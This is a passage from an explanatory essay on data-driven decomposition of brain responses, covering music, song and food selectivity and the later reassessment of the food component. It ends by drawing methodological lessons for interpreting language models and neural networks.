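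The three most consistent profiles were selective for bodies, faces and scenes, in that order. To avoid circular analysis, Vul and colleagues proposed a category from the single image with the strongest response, then tested it on the other 68. They also grouped voxels using half of the images and found the same preferences in those voxels' responses to the other half. The voxels in these three groups lay where localizers find the known regions, although the algorithm had no information about position. Lashkari's (2011) doctoral thesis reports the same three selectivities, but it also used 69 images and is probably not an independent replication.

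Three of the other reliable profiles closely resembled ones from the occipital cortex at the back of the brain, where early visual processing occurs. The remaining one, "system 5," responded strongly to bodies and animals. It responded weakly to trees, so "living things" doesn't describe it, and weakly to faces, which also rules out "animate things." It appeared in similar places across people, mostly to the side of the face-selective voxels. Vul and colleagues did not interpret it and recommended testing it with new stimuli.

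Vul and colleagues call a profile "dominant" if it is consistent across people, even if it is uncommon in the brain. System 5 averaged 842 voxels per person, compared with 441 for scenes, 302 for faces and 189 for bodies. These three well-known selectivities together accounted for only about a fifth of the voxels analyzed, and one person's body group had a single voxel.

The choice of ten groups had a limited effect on the results. With 25 groups, the body profile split into two similar ones, and most of the other additions came from dividing voxels that had no clear preference. However, the method looks for profiles that many voxels share, so it could miss a code spread over many voxels that each respond slightly differently, as Vul and colleagues acknowledge. Haxby and colleagues had proposed such a code.

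Van Dyck and colleagues allowed for such mixtures in their study of face, body and scene areas. Most of the components in an area related to its preferred category, often distinguishing between examples of it, but some related to other things. Even the most selective voxels contained several components. The components clustered within the area but also extended far beyond it across the visual cortex. These results support both sides of the dispute over localizers. The areas are real and consistent, but a single category label leaves out much of the information in them.

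### A response to music

Norman-Haignere and colleagues had less to check their components against than vision researchers, who could use regions they already knew. Few earlier studies of hearing had found responses specific to music. The team began with 280 everyday sounds, removed those that online listeners often failed to recognize, kept the 160 that people said they heard most often, and added five clips of foreign speech. Ten people listened to each two-second sound several times in a row and pressed a button when one repetition was quieter.

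The researchers looked at what drove each component only after the algorithm had finished. Two components responded mainly to low and high frequencies, respectively, and their weights were greatest in the parts of the primary auditory cortex already known to prefer those frequencies. This was a useful check because the method recovered a well-established map without being given it. Another component responded to sounds that change rapidly, and another to sounds with pitch. Standard acoustic measures explained 67 to 86 percent of the reliable variation in these four components.

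Acoustics explained much less about the other two components. One responded to speech, at least as strongly to foreign speech as to English, so its response could not have depended on understanding the words. The other responded to music. Listeners had classed 28 of the 30 sounds that drove it most as music, and the exceptions were wind chimes and a ringtone. For both components, listeners' category labels explained more than 80 percent of the reliable variation, and acoustic measures added little.

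Components overlap in the most music-selective voxels, and these voxels' responses declined gradually from one sound to the next, whereas the music component's response was nearly all or nothing. Acoustic measures and category labels explained about equal amounts of these voxels' responses. One reason is that the pitch component contributed about a fifth of the total weight in the voxels where the music component was most significant. Most music has pitch, so a researcher who compared these voxels' responses to music and other sounds could easily have concluded that the voxels responded to pitch.

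The components did not depend much on which sounds the researchers included. When they reran the analysis on random sets of 100 of the 165 sounds, the new profiles typically correlated with the original ones at above 0.95. This shows that no small group of sounds produced the result, but it can't show whether adding new kinds of sound would change the components.

The listeners had no formal musical training in the previous five years, but some had taken lessons earlier in life. In a 2021 follow-up, Dana Boebinger and colleagues therefore scanned ten people with almost no musical training as they listened to 192 sounds. They found a very similar music component in a similar place. It also responded strongly to unfamiliar styles, such as Balinese gamelan, and to drumming with little melody. This response evidently doesn't require musical training, though everyone in the study had heard music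 throughout their lives.

### From music to song

Electrodes placed directly on the brain measure activity much more precisely than a scanner, but surgeons place them only where there is a medical reason to. In *A neural population selective for song in human auditory cortex*, Norman-Haignere, Feather and colleagues (2022) played the same 165 sounds to 15 patients and obtained reliable responses from 272 electrodes, more than a quarter of them in one person.

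This time they used a factorization that allowed no negative values, which suited the data because sounds almost always raised activity at the electrodes above its level in silence. It also favored responses that were sparse and changed smoothly over time. They could estimate about 15 components before predictions of held-out data got worse, and they considered ten of these reliable. Speech and music again had separate components, and a new component responded to every clip of music with singing and to almost nothing else.

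The song component's response to sung music was larger than the sum of its responses to speech and instrumental music, so it can't simply be a combination of the two. Because the method describes each electrode as a sum of components, it could already account for an electrode that responded to both the words and the tune by adding the speech and music components. Ten of the patients also heard new recordings, along with synthetic versions that matched their frequencies and rates of change but lacked their higher-level structure. The song component responded to the real singing and hardly at all to the synthetic versions, although only two of the new recordings contained singing.

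Norman-Haignere and colleagues also looked for song selectivity in individual electrodes, using separate data to choose the electrodes and to measure their responses. They found seven electrodes selective for song, in three patients, as well as 11 selective for music and 173 for speech. The song result matters because an electrode records from a particular patch of tissue and is not a mathematical construct like a component.

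They then ran a hypothesis-led analysis, in which an algorithm used the labels to learn a weighted sum of electrodes that responded only to song. This also worked when tested on sounds the algorithm had not learned from. When they discarded all the data from the three patients with song-selective electrodes, which removed 122 of the 272 electrodes, the unsupervised method no longer found song, but the method with labels still did. The algorithm could not produce a song response from standard acoustic measures, so it is unlikely that it would have produced one from whatever data it was given.

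Failing to find something is therefore weak evidence that it is absent, particularly with little data. What the method finds also depends on the measuring instrument. The electrode components predicted more than 95 percent of the reliable variation in the scanner's speech and music components, but the scanner's components could not predict the response to song, which appeared only weakly in the voxels.

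*Speech and music recruit frequency-specific distributed and overlapping cortical networks* (2024), another study of patients with electrodes, came to a different view of the auditory cortex. It classified each recording site by whether speech and music changed its activity from a baseline and whether its responses to the two differed, and found that activity in most regions was not selective for either one. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Norman-Haignere and colleagues counted an electrode as speech-selective if it responded significantly more to speech than to any other category except sung music, so it could still respond to instrumental music. The 2024 study distinguishes selective sites from sites that merely prefer one kind of sound. It also counted decreases in activity, and analyzed recording sites directly without separating the components that might overlap in them.

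### Thousands of patterns from photographs

With about 10,000 photographs per person, researchers can look for far more than ten profiles. Wasserman and colleagues took this approach furthest by comparing several methods on the same scans and using AI models to name the patterns. They scored each pattern for a concept based on how many of the pattern's top images showed that concept.

The table gives the share of concepts in their dictionary for which each method found at least one pattern scoring above 0.5 in one participant. The last column adds responses that a neural network predicted for photographs the person had never seen.

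| Method (single run) | Measured responses only | With predicted responses |
|---|---|---|
| Individual voxels, no decomposition | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| Principal component analysis | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| Non-negative factorization | 1.3% | 5.5% |
| Independent component analysis | 0.8% | 18.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 5.6% | 15.7% |

With measured responses alone, two of the four decomposition methods did worse than leaving the voxels as they were. Independent component analysis moved from last to first with more data, probably because it needs many examples to estimate components reliably. The ranking therefore depends as much on the amount of data as on the methods. Different methods also found different concepts, and combining sparse autoencoders with independent component analysis raised the share to 21.5 percent.

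The patterns included ones for surfing, soccer, tennis, jumping and brushing teeth in an area known to respond to bodies, and ones for landscapes, commercial buildings and stone architecture in an area known to respond to scenes. Some of these distinctions are finer than those reported in earlier work.

The scores are generous, however, because Wasserman and colleagues raised the score of uncommon concepts by up to a factor of two. A pattern could therefore reach 0.5 when only a quarter of its top images showed the concept. They guarded against circular analysis by matching patterns to concepts on one half of the images and scoring them on the other half. The predicted responses come from a network that processes the images, so a pattern learned from them may partly reflect how that network represents pictures. They reduced this risk by also scoring every pattern on measured scans.

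### Using a language model's features to read the brain

Language is harder to study this way because sentences differ in so many respects that a researcher may not know what the ones driving a component have in common. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used features from a sparse autoencoder as a ready-made vocabulary for describing sentences. They reanalyzed scans of eight people listening to 200 sentences, each played three times.

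Tuckute and colleagues had earlier applied principal component analysis to these scans and found two main components. One tracked how hard a sentence was to process, and the other how abstract or concrete its meaning was. Lepori and colleagues ran the same sentences through Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, and converted its activations into about 32,000 sparse autoencoder features. For each voxel, a regression selected the features that best predicted its responses, typically about 18. Lepori and colleagues also included surprisal, a measure of how unlikely the words are according to the language model's predictions.

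The first check of the method used voxels whose behavior was already partly understood. For voxels that respond to difficult sentences, surprisal alone predicted the responses, and adding features did not significantly improve the predictions. For voxels that prefer abstract sentences, the regression selected a feature for scenery in 156 of 160 cases. The feature had a negative sign, meaning that descriptions of places lowered these voxels' responses, which fits the earlier interpretation.

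They then looked at what they call "ghost" voxels, which respond reliably to language but have little to do with either main component. Most remained unexplained, but 32 of the 160 they examined formed a coherent group, in which the features that predicted one voxel also predicted the others. These features concerned pronouns and people, including people's emotions, relationships and actions.

Lepori and colleagues kept the group's ten features fixed and searched 1,490 more ghost voxels for the same pattern. It appeared clearly in five of the eight participants. In those five, 143 of the 178 matching voxels (80 percent) were in the left temporoparietal junction, an area that other studies link to reasoning about what people think. That area held only 23 percent of the voxels that the features predicted well but in a different pattern. The search used no information about location, so this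 agreement in location is good evidence that the group is real. It is less certain that these voxels are the ones that handle reasoning about minds, because the participants had not done a localizer task for it.

Across the language network as a whole, the regressions used 828 of the autoencoder's features. The autoencoder orders its features from general to specific, and the regressions relied disproportionately on the first 128, or 0.4 percent of all its features. The brain may represent language in similarly broad terms, but voxels may also be too coarse to reveal anything finer, as Lepori and colleagues recognize.

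Some of the most useful features had little to do with meaning. Two that the regressions often selected are active only on the first token of a sentence. The researchers averaged each feature over all the tokens in a sentence, so a feature with a value of 10 on the first token and 0 elsewhere would average 1 in a ten-token sentence and 0.5 in a twenty-token one. The averages for these two features therefore depended on the sentence's length in tokens. Every sentence had the same number of words, so those with more tokens contained more rare words that the model had split into pieces. A researcher who read only the passages that activated these features would have had trouble guessing why they predicted brain activity.

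### Why "hypothesis-free" still depends on the stimuli

Vul and colleagues gave their algorithm no categories, but they drew the 69 images from nine categories, including the three best-known ones. They sampled the categories about equally to avoid favoring faces. The set contained no pictures of food or written words, so the analysis could not have found the response to food that Khosla and colleagues later reported, or the already known region for written words.

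How often something appears in the pictures also affects whether a decomposition will find it. Suppose a component responds 1 to pictures of food and 0 to everything else. Its variance across the pictures is p(1 − p), where p is the share that show food. The variance is 0.09 if 10 percent of the pictures show food but only about 0.01 if 1 percent do, in which case noise could easily hide the same neurons' response.

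Using thousands of natural photographs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The photographs that Wasserman and colleagues analyzed come from COCO, a collection built around some 80 kinds of common object, including frisbees, surfboards, tennis rackets and toothbrushes. Several of the sports and actions among their patterns closely match this list. The brain may well distinguish these activities, but a different collection would probably have produced a different set of patterns. Similarly, Norman-Haignere and colleagues chose sounds that people hear often, a reasonable way to represent daily life, and then added foreign speech to test a specific idea about meaning.

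Components are also hard to interpret when features of the stimuli always occur together. Every sung clip in the electrode study had instruments in the background, so the results do not show whether the song component would respond to a voice singing alone. Vul and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a profile that reflects a category from one that reflects the visual properties that go with it. In their images, the faces tended to be round and the scenes filled a rectangular frame. To separate category from visual properties, researchers need new pictures that have one without the other, such as round objects that are not faces.

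## What happened when the newly discovered food response was tested with controlled images?

The response to food was the most surprising result of decomposing visual cortex responses, because earlier researchers had looked for a food response and not found it. Two years after reporting it, members of the same laboratory scanned new people using pictures designed to separate food from its usual surroundings. The preference for food appeared with some kinds of pictures but not others.

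### Early searches for a food region

Downing and Kanwisher did not find a food response with textures in 1999. In 2006 Downing and others tested isolated pictures from a range of categories and also found no robust selectivity for fruits or vegetables. *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a meta-analysis in which only 41 percent of 17 experiments contributed to food-related clusters in the fusiform gyrus and part of the frontal cortex.

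Researchers who did find responses to food usually attributed them to attention, hunger or the value of the food rather than to vision itself. Adamson and Troiani compared brain responses to 80 pictures of food with responses to pictures of faces, places and clocks, and reported a food response that overlapped the fusiform face area. They relied mainly on group averages, which Jain and colleagues think may have blurred two neighboring areas into one.

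### Three analyses of the same scans

In 2022, Khosla and colleagues applied non-negative factorization to the Natural Scenes Dataset and found five components that were consistent across people. Together, these explained about half of the repeatable variation in the reliable voxels of people whose data had not been used to find them. Four matched responses that researchers already knew about, to scenes, faces, written words and bodies. The other, which was the third most consistent, responded to food, including pizza, broccoli and bananas.

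To avoid fooling themselves, the researchers analyzed four of the eight participants first, then publicly registered their methods and hypotheses before analyzing the other four. The components found in the second group closely matched those found in the first.

Photographs of food tend to have warm colors, curved shapes and rich textures, so the component might have been responding to any of these instead of to food. After Khosla and colleagues controlled for such properties statistically, its response still correlated at 0.58 with how prominent people judged the food in each picture to be. When they controlled for food instead, its response correlated at only 0.16 with a measure of warm, object-like color. The component also responded more strongly to food in cool colors than to other things in warm colors.

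Next, the researchers searched for pairs of photographs, one with food and one without, that produced similar activations in a late layer of an image-recognition network. The food photograph still drew the stronger response. Finally, they repeated the factorization on equal numbers of photographs from nine categories. This produced components selective for faces and food, but none as selective for airplanes, clocks, horses, elephants, giraffes, trucks or motorcycles. A category therefore doesn't get its own component just because it is common among the photographs.

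Khosla and colleagues built a model to predict the component's response to any image, using features from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. For photographs and people not used to fit the model, its predictions correlated with the measured response at 0.83. They then ran the model on 1.2 million images, and the 1,000 images with the highest predicted responses all contained food. The same was true when they converted every image to greyscale.

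Khosla and colleagues also gave the model the textures that Downing and Kanwisher had used in 1999. It predicted a stronger response to the food textures, although Downing and Kanwisher had measured no such difference. Khosla and colleagues suggested that the earlier study had missed the response because food neurons share voxels with other neurons. As evidence, they reported that the component's correlation with the food ratings was 0.53, compared with 0.41 for the voxels where it had the most weight, and that there was no such gap for faces. They concluded that the component responds "to food per se."

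Two other groups analyzed the same scans at about the same time. Jain and colleagues hand-labeled the contents, setting and viewing distance of 1,000 photographs. They found two strips of food-selective cortex, one on each side of the fusiform face area. Both strips remained when the group excluded photographs taken from within arm's reach.

In *Color-biased regions in the ventral visual pathway are food-selective*, Pennock, Racey and colleagues instead started with color, locating regions whose responses rose with a photograph's color saturation. They then noticed that the pictures producing the strongest responses were full of food. In a regression with six image properties, food was the strongest predictor for 69 to 92 percent of the voxels, depending on the region, and saturation for 7 percent at most. Color still had a smaller effect of its own, even in pictures without food. All six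 properties together explained only 11 to 15 percent of the variation in the regions' average responses. Much of the rest could be noise or the effect of something nobody had measured.

Both groups found food-selective voxels with ordinary statistical tests. Mixing within voxels may have weakened the response in earlier studies, but this is unlikely to be the only reason those studies missed it.

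Pennock and colleagues call the agreement among the three laboratories "strongly convergent." The laboratories worked independently but studied the same eight people and used the same collection of photographs, so anything that usually accompanies food in those photographs could have misled all of them. For example, Pennock and colleagues report that pictures of food also activated the earliest visual areas, probably because their brightness varied in a more complex way. Khosla and colleagues recovered the food component from a separate dataset, but that dataset also consists of photographs.

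Jain and colleagues ran a localizer on four new people. They showed each person 82 grayscale pictures of food on scrambled backgrounds and compared the brain's responses with those to faces, bodies, houses and words. Each person had a food-selective area next to the fusiform face area, although its exact position varied more than that of other regions. Jain and colleagues concluded that the food response didn't require color or a natural scene.

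The result for color is convincing. The localizer showed a stronger response to food than to four other categories, each with its own well-known brain region, but the comparison pictures included no everyday objects. A region that responded equally to an apple, a hammer and a shoe would also have passed this test.

### New pictures for new people

Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024) made the missing comparison in *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex*. They scanned six new people and measured the component itself, which required finding it in brains whose data had not been used in the original factorization.

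In the earlier notation, X ≈ RW. The first study had already provided R, the components' responses to each photograph. Fang and colleagues chose 50 of those photographs that would give the most precise estimates of the food component's weights, and showed them to the new participants. They used the measured responses X, together with R, to estimate the weights W. With W, they could then use the participants' responses to new pictures to estimate each component's response to those pictures.

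For example, suppose one voxel has a weight of 3 for the food component and 1 for a scene component, and a second voxel has a weight of 1 for food and 3 for scenes. A new picture produces a response of 3 in the first voxel and 1 in the second. The food component's response must then be 1 and the scene component's 0, since 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3 and 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1.

The component lay in broadly the same places as before. It also responded more to food than to other things in photographs from the original collection outside the 50, and its responses were very similar when those photographs were shown in greyscale. The preference for food was smaller but still significant with pictures of reachable spaces such as tabletops. Fang and colleagues found no preference for food with "cutout" pictures, which showed a single food or nonfood object on a white background.

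The three researchers concluded that the component does not respond selectively to all food images, and that its selectivity may depend on the surrounding context. Two of them had reported the original discovery, so they were correcting their own interpretation.

This is a conference abstract, and no full paper appears to have followed. It gives no effect sizes or margins of error, which matter most for the cutouts. Six people is a small sample for showing that a preference is absent. If the average preference for food were as large as its standard deviation across people, a conventional t-test on six people would detect it only about half the time. The abstract also doesn't mention a direct test of whether the preference was weaker for cutouts than for tabletops, and finding a significant preference for one but not the other doesn't establish a difference. But the same six people showed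 the preference with the other three kinds of picture, so the scans were sensitive enough to detect it when it was large.

The cutout result seems to conflict with Jain and colleagues' localizer, which also used isolated food. The comparison pictures probably explain much of the difference. Fang and colleagues compared isolated food with isolated objects, while Jain and colleagues compared it with faces, bodies, houses and words. An area that responds somewhat to objects of any kind could produce both results. The studies also measured different things, since Fang and colleagues estimated a component and Jain and colleagues tested individual voxels.

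### What else could drive the response?

Carnegie Mellon University, where Jain and colleagues did their work, reports in *Researchers propose framework to identify food selectivity origins in the brain* that food shown in context produced responses beyond those to food shown alone. The researchers suggest that a natural setting may call up the experience of interacting with food, and they list color, social cues and the movements of eating as signals that could contribute.

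Ritchie, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex*, propose that the relevant property is how people handle food. People pick up a sandwich, like a hammer, and move it in a familiar way toward a goal. Participants judged graspable foods and tools to have similar action-related properties, and pictures of the two produced brain responses that were similar in location, strength and pattern. Because the foods were all graspable, the result doesn't show how the same areas respond to foods that can't be grasped, such as soup.

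If this account is right, the analyses of photographs should also have found a response to tools. Ritchie, Andrews and colleagues point out that none of the three reported one, although the photographs included scissors and several kinds of utensil. Khosla and colleagues had already noticed this and suggested that selectivity for tools may lie farther to the side of the brain, outside the area they searched. Utensils are also a poor test in these photographs, because forks and knives presumably tend to appear in pictures of meals.

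Each explanation fits a different brain region in a study with a wider set of stimuli. In *Object dimensions underlying food selectivity in visual cortex*, another conference abstract, Cortinovis, Orlandi and colleagues (2025) compared food with faces, bodies, hands, tools, other objects that people can handle, scenes and meaningless spiky shapes. They varied the color and arrangement of the food and objects. They found two clusters that responded to food. One was on the underside of the brain, between the face and scene regions. Clutter affected its responses, and color had a smaller effect. The other was farther to the side and partly overlapped with areas selective for tools and other objects that people handle. Neither clutter nor color affected its responses.

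The first cluster may help explain the result with cutouts. A single object on a white background has no clutter, so if the cluster distinguishes food from other things only when an image has some clutter, cutouts would remove the preference. Cortinovis and colleagues did not test this directly. The second cluster only partly supports the comparison with tools. Responses to hands overlapped with responses to tools but not with responses to food, so the cortex does not respond to food simply as another kind of tool.

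Evidence from monkeys makes it harder to dismiss the food response altogether. In a third conference abstract, *Food-Specific Areas in Primate Inferotemporal Cortex*, Bao and Gong (2025) describe scanning four macaques while they looked at realistic photographs and cutouts, with and without food. They found three food-selective regions and inserted probes into the middle one to record from individual neurons. Some neurons, in the deeper layers of the cortex, responded more to realistic pictures of food, while others, nearer the surface, were selective for cutout food.

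When Bao and Gong compared the neurons' average responses with human scans for the same pictures, the best-matching parts of the human brain overlapped considerably with its food areas. If people have both types of neuron in similar numbers, it is surprising that the human component didn't respond at all to cutout food, because a voxel usually spans much of the cortex's depth and would combine signals from both types. People may have fewer neurons of the second type, or six participants may have been too few to reveal them.

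### Is a category the right description?

All these studies test whether the cortex responds to the category of food or to something that accompanies it. Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2024), three of whom also worked on the study of graspable foods, argue in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex* that this question is misleading. They accept that the selective responses are robust, but think this part of the cortex is organized around what people need to see in order to act.

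Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues' main example is a jogger who meets a woman walking a dog. To get past safely, the jogger needs to know how wet the grass is, how far the nearest tree is, where the woman is looking and how firmly she is holding the leash. In standard accounts, faces serve social interaction and scenes serve navigation, but here the jogger uses a face to navigate. If the jogger stops to pet the dog, the same details matter to different degrees. The researchers conclude that a fixed link between a category and a function can't describe such behavior. They also point out that people rarely categorize things just for the sake of it outside a laboratory or classroom.

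They also argue that a typical experiment can make a gradual change look like a sharp boundary, because it compares only a few conditions and reports their averages. Suppose a region's responses to 720 kinds of object are spread evenly from 0 to 2. The nine highest would average almost 2, and nine from the middle would average 1. Charting only these averages would show the same twofold preference that Kanwisher reported for the fusiform face area, although the full set has no dividing line.

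Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues show something similar in real data from three people who saw pictures of 720 kinds of object. In a face-selective region, nine face-related kinds of object clearly produced a stronger average response than nine others. But the responses to all 720 kinds formed a single, lopsided distribution, with no separate group for faces.

However, a smooth distribution in scanner data does not rule out neurons with sharp preferences. If each voxel mixes several groups of neurons, that is enough to blur a boundary, as apparently happened for music in the auditory cortex. The nine-category analysis by Khosla and colleagues is also hard to explain with a purely gradual account, because food and faces produced distinct components while the other seven categories did not.

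The cortex could be organized by behavior or around important categories, and either account could explain why food stands out and giraffes do not. To choose between them, researchers need cases where the two accounts predict different results. Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues suggest that if behavior is the organizing principle, different stimuli relevant to the same behavior should activate overlapping areas. The overlap between food and tools fits this prediction. The lack of overlap between food and hands fits less well, because people commonly eat with their hands. *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex* (van Dyck and Dobs, May 2026) still described it as unclear how widely this kind of selectivity extends beyond the familiar categories.

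### Which claim survived?

Certain parts of the visual cortex still responded more to photographs of food than to other photographs when tested in new people and without color. The stronger claim implied by the label "food-selective", that food itself produces the response wherever it appears, did not hold up. The evidence against that claim is preliminary, but the evidence for it was weaker than the number of tests suggested, because nearly all of them showed food in its usual surroundings.

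To see why this matters, consider a simplified example in which each original photograph shows both food and a table setting, or neither. The table below gives four rules for the component's response. Each number is the response to a picture with food minus the response to its comparison picture.

| What the component responds to | Original photographs | Tabletops with and without food | Cutouts of food and other objects |
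|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The setting only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Food and the setting, half each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half the setting, half food within a setting | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

All four rules fit the original photographs perfectly, so more photographs of the same kind could not show which rule is right. The results from Fang and colleagues most resemble the last row, with a large preference for food in the original photographs, a smaller one in the tabletop images and none in the cutouts. In real image collections, food sometimes appears without a table and tables often appear without food, which gives researchers some evidence about the right rule. But those pictures are a minority, so a model can get them wrong and still predict most responses well.

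Khosla and colleagues fitted their predictive model to photographs from the original collection, so its accuracy of 0.83 applies to pictures of that kind. They also ran it on 1.2 million more images, which showed a much greater variety of food, but most of these were also ordinary photographs. The model's prediction for an isolated object or a texture depends heavily on how CLIP represents it. CLIP learned from captions, and a caption is likely to mention a banana whether it is in a fruit bowl or on a blank page. The model could therefore predict a strong response to isolated food because CLIP represents the two bananas similarly, even if the visual cortex responds to them differently.

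Downing and Kanwisher's negative result for the 1999 textures has two possible explanations. They may have missed a real response because of mixing within voxels, as the model's prediction seemed to suggest. Or the prediction may have been wrong because the textures were so unlike the pictures used to fit the model, in which case the negative result was correct for textures. Researchers could find out which explanation is right by showing the textures to new participants and measuring the component's response.

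## Which differences between brains and neural networks change the lessons?

The food studies were limited by noisy scans, voxels that combine signals from many neurons, small groups of people, and photographs that rarely showed food by itself. The problems that come from the scanner disappear when researchers study an AI model, but those that come from how researchers choose inputs and draw conclusions remain.

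As physical systems, brains and artificial networks have little in common. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb says that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all." But a lesson about method can carry over between very different systems if researchers face the same difficulty in studying both.

| | Brain scans | Language models | Effect on the lessons |
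|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Indirect and noisy | Complete and exact | Noise corrections matter much less |
| Inputs | Usually hundreds or thousands | Millions | Small samples are easier to avoid, but biased ones do as much harm |
| Mixing | Neurons share voxels | Concepts share units | Decomposition matters more |
| Patterns extracted | Usually a handful | Thousands or more | Chance matches are a greater danger |
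| Removing a part | Rarely possible in people | Exact and reversible | Causal tests are easier but can still mislead |
| Finding the same part elsewhere | Similar but shifting locations | Identical in copies, no fixed match between separately trained models | Localizers matter less within a model and more between models |

### Exact recordings and biased samples

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by the AI researcher Chris Olah, lists the advantages of studying artificial networks. Researchers can record every unit's response to millions of inputs and return later to the same units. They also know the strength of every connection, which even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would not show.

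Some of the brain researchers' precautions are unnecessary with neural networks. In the language scans that Lepori and colleagues reanalyzed, people heard every sentence three times, which helped separate the response from the noise. Repeating a sentence to a model would not help, because the model produces the same numbers each time.

Chance still affects which inputs a study includes. Suppose a researcher draws two random sets of 50 passages from the same source and compares a unit's average activation on each. The averages will typically differ by about √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2 standard deviations, even though the sets don't differ systematically. Recording the unit's activations on the same passages again can't reduce this error, so researchers still need new passages to check a result.

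More inputs of the same kind also don't remove bias. If every passage about fraud in a collection uses legal vocabulary, even a million such passages can't show whether a unit responds to fraud or to the vocabulary, just as ordinary photographs couldn't separate food from its setting. But the problem is much easier to fix in a model. A researcher can write passages about fraud in plain language in an afternoon, whereas Fang and colleagues had to scan six more people.

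For image networks, researchers can create an input by adjusting random noise until a unit responds strongly. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* argues that everything in the resulting picture is there because it made the unit respond more. This makes the method useful for finding responses nobody thought to test, but Hu and colleagues warn that such pictures can look compelling and still have little to do with the network's computation.

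### Mixed voxels and overlapping concepts

Some of the mixing of signals in brain scans comes from the instrument. For example, electrodes revealed a response to song that hardly appeared in voxels. In a language model, researchers can already record individual units, and single units still respond to several unrelated concepts, so a better instrument can't remove this overlap. Brain researchers face both kinds of mixing, because single neurons can also respond to several kinds of feature, as Sharkey and colleagues note.

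A network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of activations. For example, two units could represent three concepts:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A passage containing only A, at strength 1, produces activations of 1 and 0. But A at strength 2 with B and C at strength 1 produces the same activations, since 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 and 0.87 − 0.87 = 0. Even a perfect recording can't distinguish the two cases. A sparse autoencoder would return the first because it needs only one active feature. This is a reasonable guess if most passages involve few concepts, but it is an assumption, like those brain researchers use to choose among decompositions.

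The number of patterns differs too. Norman-Haignere and colleagues used six components, while Lepori and colleagues used an autoencoder with about 32,000 features, several times its number of input units.

With so many features, some will match almost any concept by chance. In the earlier example of two random sets of 50 passages, if the patterns are independent and their differences follow a bell curve, the largest difference among six components would average about 0.25 standard deviations. Among 32,000 features, it would average about 0.8, which could easily be mistaken for a real preference. The rule against selecting and measuring on the same data therefore matters more for autoencoder features than for cortical components, even though the network recordings contain no noise.

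### The same part in another individual

Brain researchers use localizers largely because a region's position varies from person to person. This problem doesn't arise within a single AI model. For example, unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responds to cars, and anyone with a copy of that network can study the same unit.

Ten laboratories that study copies of one model still have a sample of one, whereas Vul and colleagues could test whether their profiles recurred across 11 people. To make a general claim about language models, researchers must compare separately trained models, whose parts are harder to match than those of different brains. The fusiform face area is in roughly the same place in most people, but unit 447 in one network has no special relationship to unit 447 in another, so researchers have to match parts by what they do.

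Broad structure may be easier to match than individual parts. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a network's overall method for a task can stay fairly consistent across training and model sizes while the parts that carry it out change. Individual sparse autoencoder features can also differ between training runs even when the broader sets of directions they occupy do not.

### A complete recording of a computer chip

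Ba notes in *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that neuroscientists can record far more brain activity than they could a decade ago but still lack a theory of how that activity produces intelligent behavior. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) asked whether better data would be enough. They applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early Apple and Atari machines that engineers understand completely. A simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors as the chip started the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

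They first disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first image. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. Transistors carry out simple operations, such as steps in addition, that many programs use, so it would be naive to call some of these 186 "Donkey Kong transistors."

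Selectivity was also misleading. The activity of a few transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the ones Jonas and Kording presented had no direct role in setting that brightness. When they averaged activity over regions of the chip, much as a scanner does with neurons, they saw rhythms like those in brains. The rhythms were a by-product of the computation and revealed little about how the chip worked.

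Jonas and Kording then used non-negative factorization to reduce the activity of all the transistors to six components, which they compared with 25 known signals inside the chip. Some components matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The method had found real variables without using labels, but these variables gave little insight into how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording had also set the number of components by hand, choosing six because it gave the most interpretable results.

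"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" acknowledges that the chip only started the games, so many of its operations could not appear in the components the analysis found. Researchers who knew that the chip contained circuits for addition could have searched for them, so even with a complete recording, they still needed a good hypothesis.

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some of the audience said he was attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison with brains "provocative, but misleading" because brains behave variably, change as they learn, and have circuits that can take over when others fail. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, was more sympathetic and agreed that current methods might never explain how the brain computes.

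In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster adds that destroying neurons tends to change behavior subtly, whereas the chip either ran a game or crashed. In one experiment, zebrafish larvae swam more often after researchers destroyed an area thought to be important for swimming. Benster also says Jonas and Kording left out experiments that stimulate small groups of cells, which might have shown how parts of the chip transform their inputs.

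Researchers can record everything in a language model and repeat a computation exactly, as they can with the chip, so Sejnowski's point about variability has little force. But the model acquired its connections through learning, as the brain did, and some of its parts can make up for the loss of others. The chip study is most relevant as a warning about inputs, because using three similar tasks made general-purpose parts look specialized, even with perfect data. A careful researcher would have tried more programs before concluding that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong, so the study is evidence against careless use of these methods more than against the methods themselves.

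In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes artificial networks as a better testing ground for these tools because they are at least roughly similar to biological networks.

### From finding a part to explaining it

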